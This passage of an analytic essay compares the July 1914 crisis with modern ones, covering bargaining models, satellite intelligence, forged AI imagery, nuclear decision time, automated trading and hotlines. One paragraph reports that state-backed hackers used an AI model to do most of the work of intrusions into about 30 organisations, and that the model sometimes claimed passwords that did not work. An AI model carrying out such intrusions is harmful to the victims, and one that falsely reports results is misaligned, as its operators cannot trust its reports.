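An AI lead may also be brief. Brundage expects other states to be close behind the United States by default, partly because companies cannot yet stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. A shortage of computing power would, however, limit what those states could do with stolen models. Russia's growing population and industry were likely to give it a lasting advantage, which Germany could not steal. A state that is behind but expects to catch up within a year or two has far less reason to risk war than Moltke thought he had.

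A brief lead has the opposite effect on the state in front. If its leaders think AI has given them a real military advantage that will last eighteen months, they have eighteen months to use it. They would be under more time pressure than Germany was, and they would have the better weapons.

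## Satellites and intelligence

The danger of a short lead in AI would depend partly on how much the two sides know about each other. In a crisis, a government wants to know where its rival's forces are, how strong they are and what the rival's leaders intend. In July 1914 the great powers found one another's armies quickly, but they were worse at judging how those armies would perform and worst at discovering intentions. Satellites have made armies far easier to find, but they help less with judging strength and hardly at all with discovering intentions.

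### What governments could learn in 1914

Every great power kept military attachés in its rivals' capitals to attend manoeuvres and read the military press. Consuls and paid agents watched railway stations. Germany's army intelligence service, under Major Walter Nicolai, also used "tension travellers", who went into Russia during a crisis to look for signs of mobilisation. Ulrich Trumpener's *War Premeditated?* (1976) describes their work. One returned from his second trip to Warsaw and reported seeing many troop trains heading from Kiev towards the Austrian border. A resident agent cabled that a Russian division had left Poltava for Kiev.

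These reports arrived quickly but were often wrong. Around 26 July the German and French attachés in St Petersburg both thought Russia had begun mobilising in the Kiev and Odessa districts, which it had not. When Russia did order general mobilisation four days later, Berlin was somewhat sceptical at first. German generals on the frontier were less surprised. That morning, General Hermann von François had telegraphed his wife in a private code that the "music" was about to start. Red posters calling up reservists soon confirmed the mobilisation.

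The size of each army was largely public, since parliaments voted the money for it. Francis Gavin, a historian of international security, points out in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that railways were also impossible to hide and fairly easy to compare. But the general staffs could not tell from the numbers how a rival would use its men. The French knew roughly how many reserve divisions Germany had but assumed it would not put them in the front line, so they underestimated the force coming through Belgium. The Germans expected Russia to be slow, but Russian troops crossed into East Prussia on 17 August, less than three weeks after mobilisation began.

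Intentions were hardest to learn, partly because Vienna and Berlin worked to conceal them. According to the online essay *The View from Germany*, the Austro-Hungarian ministers arrived at Berchtold's house in unmarked vehicles on 19 July to settle the ultimatum. Moltke was then at a spa and Wilhelm was cruising off Norway. Even so, a retired Austrian diplomat told the British ambassador in mid-July that a harsh note was coming, and the ambassador told his Russian colleague. The Italian foreign minister heard something similar from a German diplomat and cabled it to his missions abroad. Austrian codebreakers, who could read the Italian cipher, discovered the leak.

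Sazonov therefore had a warning, and on 18 July he raised the matter with Austria-Hungary's ambassador. He told an official afterwards that the ambassador had been as gentle as a lamb, and he stopped worrying for a few days. A better spy service might have helped him, but Berlin could not have learned from spies what Britain would do, because the British cabinet did not decide until 2 August.

### What they can learn now

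In 1912 Austria-Hungary mobilised in Galicia unnoticed. A large modern state could hardly do the same against another. The United States, Russia and China photograph one another's bases from orbit, and use radar satellites to observe them at night and through cloud. They also intercept messages and record radar and radio signals. Full rail yards and crowded airfields would reveal a general mobilisation within hours.

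Private companies now sell satellite images of a quality that only superpowers had in the Cold War. Vantor, an American company, says it photographs about 7 million square kilometres a day and can return to the same spot 12 to 15 times a day. Its images show details about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The European Union's Copernicus programme provides free but coarser images, in which each pixel covers a ten-metre square of ground. They can show a large new camp but not an individual vehicle.

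No staff of human analysts could look at all these pictures. Software trained on labelled images can mark the vehicles in a new image, or compare today's picture with last week's and point out the changes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, has said that his troops use AI to "analyse large volumes of data within seconds" and that a human always makes the final decision (*Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs*, The National, 2026).

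Suppose such software examines a million objects, of which 200 are missile launchers. It recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes one in a thousand of the other objects for a launcher. It will then report about 1,190 launchers, and only 190 of them will be real. Errors of that kind matter little for judging whether 100,000 soldiers have gathered near a border, but a great deal for locating one particular launcher.

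### How shared knowledge makes a bargain possible

Fearon's bargaining model shows how better information could prevent a war. Suppose A and B again dispute something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is then better for both than war.

Now suppose A wrongly believes that its chance of winning is 0.75. It expects 0.75 − 0.1 from fighting, so it demands at least 0.65. B knows the true odds and will concede at most 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.6, so no deal is possible. If A learns the true odds, its minimum falls to 0.4, and both sides would again accept any settlement between 0.4 and 0.6.

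A deal is possible as long as A puts its chance of winning at no more than 0.7, so A can overestimate by as much as 0.2, the combined cost of the war. Smaller overestimates by both sides can also rule out a deal. If A and B each put their own chance at 0.62, A demands at least 0.52 and B concedes at most 0.48.

Satellite pictures are useful here because A takes them itself and can check them without having to trust B. If B boasted about its army, A would discount the boast.

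But a photograph cannot show how much the other side minds fighting. Suppose both sides know that the odds are even and that war would cost B 0.1, but B does not know whether war would cost A 0.1 or 0.3. A determined A, with the lower cost, needs 0.4 to keep the peace, while a reluctant A will settle for 0.2. If B offers 0.4, it is sure of peace and keeps 0.6. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when A is reluctant but gets a war worth 0.4 when A is determined. If B thinks there is a three in four chance that A is reluctant, the low offer is worth 0.7 on average, so B makes it and knowingly accepts a one in four chance of war. Berlin and Vienna took a similar gamble on Russia in July 1914.

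### Ukraine, 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is the best recent test of what open intelligence can do. Russia began massing troops near the border in the autumn of 2021, and within weeks anyone could see commercial satellite pictures of them online. In early November CIA director William Burns went to Moscow and warned President Vladimir Putin by telephone that the United States government knew what he was preparing. On 3 December the *Washington Post* reported an American assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. When Russia announced in mid-February that some units were going home, Western officials contradicted it within a day or so.

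Governments still disagreed about what Putin meant to do. American and British officials expected an invasion, apparently because they had intercepts and other sources as well as images. Much of continental Europe doubted it. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March that the Americans had been right, and that his own services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. Germany's foreign intelligence chief was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road.

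By Burkhard's account, the French inferred that Putin would not invade Ukraine because doing so would be a terrible idea. They were right about the harm to Russia, but Putin seems to have expected a quick victory. A government can judge a rival's chances correctly and still misjudge its intentions, because leaders act on their own estimates of the odds.

Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, complained in January 2022 that foreign warnings were causing panic. He later said that telling Ukrainians to prepare for war would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. A government can therefore have a good reason to play down accurate intelligence, and Zelensky's public doubts may not reflect what he privately believed.

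Almost everyone misjudged the two sides' strength. Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Anyone could count the Russian tanks, but the result also depended on Ukrainian morale and on Russian fuel, tyres and planning. So the pictures did not give the two sides the shared estimate of the odds that the model requires. Even a shared estimate might not have prevented the war, since Putin may also have feared that Ukraine would be better armed and closer to the West in a few years.

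Publishing the intelligence probably did some good. On 3 February 2022 the United States announced that Russia was planning to stage a video of a Ukrainian attack as an excuse for war. Few foreign governments accepted the pretexts Russia offered, and the main Western sanctions came within days of the invasion. Austria-Hungary was far more successful in 1914 at presenting itself as the injured party. However, the United States had also made clear that it would not send its own troops. Publishing the plan removed the surprise but did not make the consequences of attacking much worse for Putin.

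### Visible forces as targets

Satellite images that show a rival's army is not preparing to attack also show where to strike it. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that commercial satellite images reach Ukrainian soldiers' phones and tablets, sometimes within 15 minutes. The images used to pass through Kyiv, which took hours or days. People involved said that the time between finding and striking a target had in some cases fallen by as much as 90 per cent.

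In a standoff over Taiwan, both sides would know that the other could see their ships, airfields and launchers. That might reassure them if neither was preparing to attack. If they were already close to war, each commander would worry about losing exposed forces to the first salvo, and so would have a reason to fire first and to start by jamming or disabling the other side's satellites. In the bargaining model, visibility makes each side's estimate of its odds of winning more accurate but can also increase the advantage of striking first. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of each force can survive a first strike, which is why hiding nuclear submarines and mobile missiles matters so much.

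### When companies withhold their pictures

Public satellite images can also disappear when a war starts. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the American company Planet Labs, which has more than 200 satellites, delayed its images of the region by four days and then by two weeks. Planet and another company, Vantor, said no government had ordered their restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians.

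In early April Planet announced that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and much of the surrounding region, including those taken since 9 March. This time it cited a request from the American government, TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reported. Planet said Washington had asked all imagery providers to do the same, according to a Reuters report carried in Dawn's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*.

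The restrictions have since loosened and then tightened again. The trade publication SatNews reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East service (*Breaking Orbital Silence*, 2026). By November, restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), which describes a *New York Times* investigation. The European Union confirmed that month that it was also restricting some images. The investigative group Bellingcat had found that free Copernicus images of Gaza and nearby areas had been arriving about a day late since March, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026).

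The American government's worry about targeting is reasonable, given what Ukrainian soldiers do with such images. But the images had also revealed more damage to American bases than the government had admitted, and had helped to document an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, says in the Space.com article *'It probably will start a precedent'* that she suspects the ban limits the American public's understanding more than it affects the battlefield.

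If the same thing happened in a crisis between the United States and China, the two governments would still have their own satellites. Everyone else would know less, including American allies deciding whether to help, neutral governments trying to mediate, and voters. In the months after war broke out in 1914, the great powers published selections of their diplomatic papers that blamed their enemies, and most people had no way to check them. Public satellite imagery made that harder in 2022. American companies may not provide it in the next crisis, and experts cited by Abdel-Ghani expect Chinese companies to take some of the business.

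### Forged pictures and false reports

Rumours and false reports also circulated in 1914. On 27 July Berchtold asked Franz Joseph to sign the declaration of war on Serbia and told him that Serbian troops had already fired on Austro-Hungarian ones near the Danube. The emperor signed, but the report was unconfirmed, and Berchtold removed the claim before sending the declaration. On 30 July a Berlin newspaper announced German mobilisation a day before the government had even declared a state of imminent war. The Russian ambassador telegraphed the news home and then had to correct it. Most historians think the story had no effect on the Tsar's decision that afternoon to order general mobilisation.

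Anyone can now make such a report with a picture attached. The *New York Times* found more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the Iran war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. One of the most widely shared was a "before and after" satellite image supposedly showing a destroyed American radar in Qatar, from the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state. Researchers found that it was an altered Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain. The cars were in the same places in both pictures, according to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*.

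The forgery was easy to expose, but the claim behind it was not entirely false. Genuine Planet images showed damage to the American radar system, according to a *Financial Times* analysis described in Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*. The defence analyst Jeremy Binnie told The National that another AI mock-up, of damage to an American naval base in Bahrain, showed "pretty much exactly what happened". Exposing a fake does not establish what happened, and a government that wants to deny a real attack can point to the fakes. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes this as trading documented reality for permanent doubt.

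It is less clear that forged images could deceive a great power's leaders into war. Their analysts can compare a suspicious picture with their own satellite images, usually within hours. The danger is greatest before that comparison, when leaders may feel they have to respond to what the public has already seen. Leaders also see images on their own phones. At the end of August 2026 President Donald Trump shared an AI-generated video that appeared to show American forces bombing Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, though no such attack had happened. Walker (2026) wrote in *Trump Shares AI Video* that it was not immediately clear whether Trump thought the video was real. Iran's leaders presumably knew that nobody was bombing the island, but they might have found it harder to judge a video of an order or a threat. Fakes also circulated during the India–Pakistan crisis of 2025.

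### Counting railways and counting chips

Armies are easier to observe now than in 1914, despite the forgeries and restrictions, but AI may be harder to observe than armies were then. Gavin contrasts the visible railways of 1914 with cyber weapons, whose strength lies mainly in software and the people who write it. Nobody can measure such weapons accurately until someone uses them. AI is similar, since a trained model is a file that its owner can copy, improve or move to a military network without changing anything a satellite can photograph.

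Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, explain in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues why this also makes AI hard to limit by treaty. They say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because two problems make each other worse. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so an inspector would have to examine a system closely to know its purpose. AI is also spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so a close examination would reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. States accepted inspections of nuclear power stations because the inspections revealed little about their tanks or aircraft. An inspector who checked an AI model properly might need to see its training data, its algorithms and how the armed forces planned to use it.

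AI may also make other weapons harder to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a cargo ship with AI navigation, which its owner could fit with missile launchers and use as a crewless warship. Warships used to be distinctive partly because they had to carry sailors. A network of farm drones could also become a reconnaissance swarm after fairly small changes.

Vaynman and Volpe think policy choices could make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles to remote underground silos to protect them and kept the space rockets above ground, which also made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to separate military from civilian AI deliberately. Members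 could put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware or keep them on separate networks, and refuse military AI to countries that did not follow the rules. Companies might join to keep selling to governments.

The proposal would help states that want to be open with one another, but it would do less to stop cheating, because a system without a watermark could still be military. Vaynman and Volpe would add audits, but thorough audits would again risk exposing secrets. They also admit that a cartel would work only if nobody could gain a large or lasting advantage by cheating. Leaders who feared that a rival could gain a decisive AI lead would not believe that this condition held.

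The equipment remains visible. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, the cooling plant and the new power lines. The research organisation Epoch AI already uses such pictures, along with building permits, to estimate the capacity of large data centres. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Intelligence agencies can therefore roughly estimate how many chips a country has, allowing for smuggling.

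These estimates are the closest equivalent to the German staff's counts of Russian railway lines, but they are less informative. A railway line could carry a known number of trains a day, whereas the same chips can train a much better model after an advance in algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when it came close to American models despite export controls. In 1914 a state moving from peace to war also had to put up posters and fill its stations with reservists. A government today could move half its computing power from commercial customers to military planning overnight, and the data centres would look the same from above.

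## Time to decide

If a government switched its data centres to military work overnight, its rivals would have very little time to notice and respond. People often confuse three kinds of speed that matter in a crisis. Message speed is how long a report or proposal takes to reach another capital in a form leaders can read. Force speed is how long an armed force takes to carry out an attack once ordered. Decision time is how long leaders have to respond after learning of an event.

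| | July 1914 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Message speed | Roughly two to six hours between capitals, including ciphering | Seconds, if someone answers |
| Force speed | About two weeks to mass an army at the frontier | About 30 minutes for a missile between continents, less for some cyberattacks, weeks for an invasion fleet |
| Decision time | 48 hours for Serbia, 12 for Russia | Minutes for a president who wants to fire before enemy missiles land, otherwise days or weeks |

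It seems natural that leaders should have less time whenever messages or weapons get faster. The record of 1914 only partly supports this.

### The telegraph in July 1914

Before the telegraph, an ambassador might wait weeks for instructions and had to rely on his own judgement. By 1914 foreign ministries could send him orders within a day and demand constant reports. The historian David Paull Nickles argues in *Under the Wire* (2003) that governments thereby lost the weeks in which tempers used to cool. Embassy staff had to encipher every outgoing message and decipher every incoming one, and some telegrams arrived garbled. Maurice Paléologue, the French ambassador in St Petersburg, wrote on 27 July that the flood of telegrams and calls was making his head spin. Stephen Kern, a historian of ideas about time, thinks that the diplomats of 1914 did not know how to manage a crisis at that pace.

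The CIA historian Donald Steury (2004), in a review also titled *Under the Wire*, admires Nickles's book but objects that speed was not the problem in July 1914, since Vienna took more than three weeks to issue its ultimatum. His objection holds for those weeks but not for the days that followed, though much of the hurry in those days was deliberate. Austria-Hungary chose to give Serbia 48 hours to reply, and Germany chose to give Russia 12. In an account excerpted in *The July Crisis*, the German government complained that Russia's answer never reached Berlin.

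The timing of the "Halt in Belgrade" proposal shows that much of the delay came from people rather than the telegraph. Serbia answered the ultimatum on the evening of 25 July, but Wilhelm did not read the text until the morning of 28 July. At 10 a.m. he wrote to Jagow that there was no longer any reason for war, and suggested that Austrian troops stop at Belgrade. At 11.10 a.m. Berchtold telegraphed a declaration of war to the Serbian prime minister, who received it at 12.30 p.m., according to *Austria-Hungary's Declaration of War with Serbia, 28 July 1914*. The telegram took only 80 minutes even though, as *The First World War* relates, it went by way of Romania because Austria-Hungary no longer had an envoy in Serbia.

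Wilhelm's suggestion had been in Berlin for twelve hours when Bethmann Hollweg sent it to Vienna at 10.15 p.m. It reached the German embassy there about six hours later, at around 4.30 a.m. If he had wanted the proposal to succeed, he could have had it in Vienna that afternoon.

Ciphering did cause some harm. Grey's private warning that Britain might not stand aside reached Berlin at 9.12 p.m. on 29 July. Late that evening Bethmann Hollweg told the British ambassador that if Britain stayed neutral, Germany would respect Dutch independence and take no French territory in Europe. The offer revealed to London that Germany was planning a war in the west and probably meant to march through Belgium. Bethmann Hollweg had probably not yet seen Grey's warning, which his clerks may still have been deciphering. With faster deciphering, he might not have made the offer.

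### Wilhelm and Nicholas

The telegrams between the Kaiser and the Tsar are the best-known attempt to use the telegraph's speed for peace. Nicholas sent his first at 1 a.m. on 29 July, according to Lupşor's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*. Wilhelm's first left Berlin at 1.45 a.m., so neither man was answering the other. Two more telegrams crossed on 31 July, according to the notes to another selection, also titled *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*.

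One telegram did halt Russia's general mobilisation for a night. At 6.30 p.m. on 29 July, Wilhelm wired Nicholas that Russia could stay out of the war with Serbia, and that Russian military measures would endanger his mediation. The message took about two hours to arrive. Nicholas had already approved general mobilisation, but he cancelled it within 20 minutes of reading the telegram, as Teodoras Žukas (2026) recounts in *Cousins on the Brink*.

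In his next telegram, sent at about 1 a.m. on 30 July, Nicholas thanked Wilhelm and mentioned that Russia had decided on its current military measures five days earlier, as a defence against Austria-Hungary. He apparently meant to reassure Wilhelm, but Wilhelm was furious because he took it to mean that Russia had gained a five-day head start while asking him to mediate. An ambassador delivering the message in person might have noticed the problem, or at least explained what the Tsar meant.

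The private messages also conflicted with official ones. On 29 July Nicholas asked why the German ambassador had spoken in a much harsher tone than Wilhelm's telegram. At 3.30 p.m. the next day Wilhelm wrote that the decision for peace or war now lay with Nicholas alone, but the telegram arrived after Nicholas had again approved general mobilisation. Wilhelm's last message, asking for an immediate answer, reached Nicholas early on 2 August, after Germany had declared war.

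Historians disagree about whether the exchange was sincere. John Röhl, Wilhelm's biographer, sees it as a German manoeuvre to put the blame on Russia. Gerd Krumeich thinks Wilhelm's first message marked a real change in German policy. Žukas sides with neither and finds that most recent historians consider the telegrams important only because they briefly delayed Russia's mobilisation. Both foreign ministries vetted or drafted the messages, which limits what they can reveal about the two men. But the telegrams did delay mobilisation, which a letter carried by train could not have done. The delay gave Nicholas a few more hours of peace, and his ministers used the next day to change his mind.

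### A president's minutes

Nuclear missiles increased the speed of attack far more than the railways did. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. American satellites detect the heat of a launch within about a minute, but radars need several more minutes to confirm it. Officers must then judge whether the attack is real, reach the president and explain the options, and crews need time to carry out an order. This leaves the president perhaps six to ten minutes to decide, and possibly none if a submarine fires from close by. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

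These figures apply only to launch on warning, which means firing after satellites and radars report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It is meant to save the missiles in fixed silos, of which the United States has about 400. The danger is a false alarm. On 9 November 1979 American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

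The same alarm is far more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 20 times as bad as losing the silo missiles to a real attack. A president should then fire only if the attack has more than about a 95 per cent chance of being real. Suppose also that the system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and never misses a real attack. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. On a crisis day, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 50, the same alarm has slightly more than a 95 per cent chance of being real, which is just enough to justify firing.

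If the president can count on submarines to retaliate, losing the silos matters much less. A mistaken launch might then be 1,000 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, and even the crisis-day alarm would fall well short of the 99.9 per cent certainty required to launch. Waiting half an hour would also show whether the attack was real, because any warheads would have landed by then. President Barack Obama's 2013 nuclear guidance told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, though it kept the option.

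A president who waits must also be confident that someone will survive to order retaliation. The Soviet Union addressed this problem in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. If leaders activated it in a crisis, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch the remaining missiles. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later explained that it was meant to restrain hotheads, because leaders who were sure of revenge had no need to fire on a doubtful warning. In this case, automation gave leaders more time. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it did not reassure Americans, and a fault in it could have been catastrophic.

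China seems to be moving towards shorter decision times. The US Department of Defense reported in December 2025 that China's satellites could detect a missile launch within about 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. This gives Chinese leaders who fear for their silos the option of firing before incoming missiles land, but it also brings the risk of false alarms.

### Machines that react to one another

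A president's forces may act quickly even if he takes his time to decide. Automated systems can produce a crisis that none of their owners intended, as happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. An investment fund wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 index of large companies. The fund used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

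Other firms' high-speed programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although the extra trading did not come from new buyers. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points that afternoon. Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

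Two American regulators published this official account in September 2010. Some economists and the exchange doubted that one fund's program deserved so much blame, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders, including on that day. The feedback among programs is less controversial.

Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies autonomous weapons, has warned of a similar "flash war". One side's automated defences might react to radar signals from the other side's drones, which might respond by jamming those defences, before either commander knew what was happening. A five-second trading pause helped in the 2010 flash crash partly because one exchange controlled the market and could impose the pause on everyone. No authority could do that to the Chinese and American forces around Taiwan. The exchanges could also cancel the most absurd trades afterwards, but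 nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Two governments could still agree beforehand on limits, such as allowing an automated system to shoot down an incoming missile but not to fire at the ship that launched it. Each would want proof that the other's software obeyed the rule, which is hard to get.

Cyberattacks are already close to machine speed. In February 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that criminal hackers took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first computer they broke into to another on the same network, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its averages do not show how much of the change was due to AI.

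In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic said that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and at its peak made thousands of requests, often several a second, though it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. People still made about four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to go from exploring a network to breaking in. The AI shortened the work between those decisions, but the hackers still took as long as they liked over each one.

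### Railways and cyber weapons

Gavin compares cyber weapons with the railways of 1914. Both began as civilian technologies that made economies richer, and both speed up war and reduce the effect of distance. Neither is decisive alone. Railways mattered in war because they delivered soldiers, and a cyberattack can help an army occupy a country but cannot occupy one itself.

Once an army had begun to move by railway timetable, its staff could hardly redirect it. Railways also left no doubt about who was attacking, since everyone could see where a train came from. Cyber weapons are flexible, and their owners can switch them between civilian and military uses unseen. Small groups as well as states can use them, and some victims may never learn who attacked them. Gavin worries most about attacks that blind an opponent's command systems, because they reward whoever attacks first and may leave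 a government assuming the worst about a battle it can no longer see.

In 1914 a state could not hide its preparations for long, and they began only after the crisis had started. In the modern form of the mobilisation race, hackers must break into a power grid or a military network long before anyone wants to disable it. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis or war, which China denied.

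A government that found such intruders during a standoff over Taiwan would have to guess whether they were spies or the start of an attack. It would probably expel them, and the other side would then face losing a weapon it had spent years preparing. If that side expected to lose the rest of its hidden access soon, it would have a reason to use it at once. Each side would be trying to act before the other discovered its access, whereas the general staffs of 1914 were trying to be ready before their opponents.

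Missiles and aircraft add a race similar to the one to mobilise in 1914. On 29 July Moltke (1914), in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, pressed Bethmann Hollweg to mobilise, arguing that Germany's position grew worse each day that its opponents prepared undisturbed. An American commander could make the same argument about Chinese missile trucks leaving their garrisons, but would worry about hours of delay rather than days, because ballistic missiles from the Chinese mainland could reach the American air base on Okinawa in roughly ten minutes.

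But much military movement is no faster than it was in 1914. China would need weeks to gather and load an invasion fleet, and American ships from California would need two to three weeks to reach Taiwan. An invasion would therefore give both governments a long warning, even if its first salvo did not. A blockade, or a strike without a landing, would give much less warning.

Cyberattacks have the advantage of being more flexible than mobilisation by rail. A government can postpone one without wrecking the rest of its war plan, whereas Russia's generals feared in 1914 that mobilising only part of the army would wreck theirs.

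### What leaders lose by waiting

The claim that faster machines lead to war faster assumes that leaders must decide as fast as their weapons can act. That is true only if waiting would cause a loss they could not accept. Germany's generals believed that two days' delay could lose them the war, although their weapons took weeks to deploy. Nuclear missiles are hundreds of times faster, but an American president with submarines at sea can wait for days. The pressure to decide quickly depends on how much of a state's force would survive if its leaders waited.

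The other assumption is that leaders with more time make more peaceful decisions. In 1962, six days of secret discussion moved Kennedy from bombing to a blockade. In 1914, Vienna took 25 days from the assassination to deliver its ultimatum, and spent them overcoming Tisza's objections and drafting demands that Serbia would reject. More time can help leaders plan a war as well as find a way out of one.

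Automation can reduce or increase the advantage of moving first. In the earlier example from Fearon's model, A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. The gap of 0.3 was larger than the combined cost of war, 0.25, so no peaceful split satisfied both sides. Suppose automatic defences react so quickly that surprise matters less, and the two probabilities become 0.65 and 0.55. A then demands at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, and B will concede up to 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.7, so they can settle. If automation instead helps the attacker find and disable B's forces before B can react, the gap grows and they again cannot settle.

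Which effect is stronger probably depends on the weapon. Automatic defences against missiles and drones seem stabilising, as long as they fire only at incoming weapons. Cyberattacks currently look worse. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had typically been present for 11 days before anyone noticed, whereas the governments of 1914 usually spotted a rival's secret preparations within 18 hours. AI may help defenders find intruders sooner, but leaders who are unsure whether it has done so may still fear that a rival will act first.

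Leaders can gain time to decide by making delay less dangerous before a crisis begins. They can disperse aircraft among more airfields, make sure command posts can keep working after an attack and prepare to run power grids by hand. During a crisis they can choose a measure that leaves the next move to the other side, as Kennedy did in the Cuban Missile Crisis. France tried something similar in 1914 when it kept its troops ten kilometres behind the frontier. This failed because Germany's war plan required an attack on France whatever the French did.

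### Institutions and hotlines

Gavin thinks that Europe's institutions in 1914 had not kept up with its railways. Armies moved faster than governments could share and discuss information, even with their own allies and generals. He imagines that a United Nations, a NATO and a body like the American National Security Council might have kept the crisis from becoming a great war. He sees a similar lag today, with most countries dividing cyber policy among several agencies.

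Of the three, the body that brings soldiers and ministers together might have helped most. At 9 p.m. on 30 July Bethmann Hollweg sent Vienna another appeal to accept mediation, and at 11.20 p.m. he told his ambassador not to act on it. The next morning Berchtold saw Moltke's telegrams, which urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise, and asked who was in charge in Berlin. A forum like the United Nations would have done less, because Vienna did not want to discuss a settlement. Gavin himself warns that political rivalries, not railways, caused the war.

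The powers of 1914 also had no permanent direct line between their leaders. Neither did the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962, when one long message from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters because its designers preferred text, which reduced the risk of misunderstanding and gave leaders time to think before replying. Satellite links, fax machines and computers have since replaced the teleprinters.

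The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft from a carrier to help. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not take them for an attack on Egypt. A hotline is well suited to preventing this kind of factual mistake, but it does little about distrust, since a leader who plans an attack can lie on it.

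The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008, but American officials have had trouble getting an answer. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, the American ambassador spent many hours trying to get Chinese officials to return his calls. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then President Joe Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said the hotlines had "rung in an empty room". In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

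Chinese officials sometimes compare crisis lines to seat belts that encourage Americans to speed, meaning that safer encounters would make it easier for the United States to send ships and aircraft close to China. The argument has some merit, since the stability-instability paradox works the same way. China may also stay silent on these lines simply because its officers cannot easily speak to foreigners before the party leadership has agreed on a position, which may take longer than the first hours of a crisis.

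China cut off most military talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries' top generals, Charles Brown and Liu Zhenli, spoke again in December 2023. In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he had agreed with his Chinese counterpart to set up new military channels. By then Trump had dismissed Brown, and in January 2026 China put Liu under investigation. As of late 2026 the two governments have several lines of communication, including one for AI incidents that Washington announced in September, but it is not yet known whether any of them would work in the first hours of a serious clash.

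## AI advice to leaders

A leader who cannot reach his rival in the first hours of a crisis has to rely on his own advisers. On 28 July and 1 August 1914, Wilhelm II's choices depended on what his advisers gave him to read or told him was possible.

### The Kaiser's advisers

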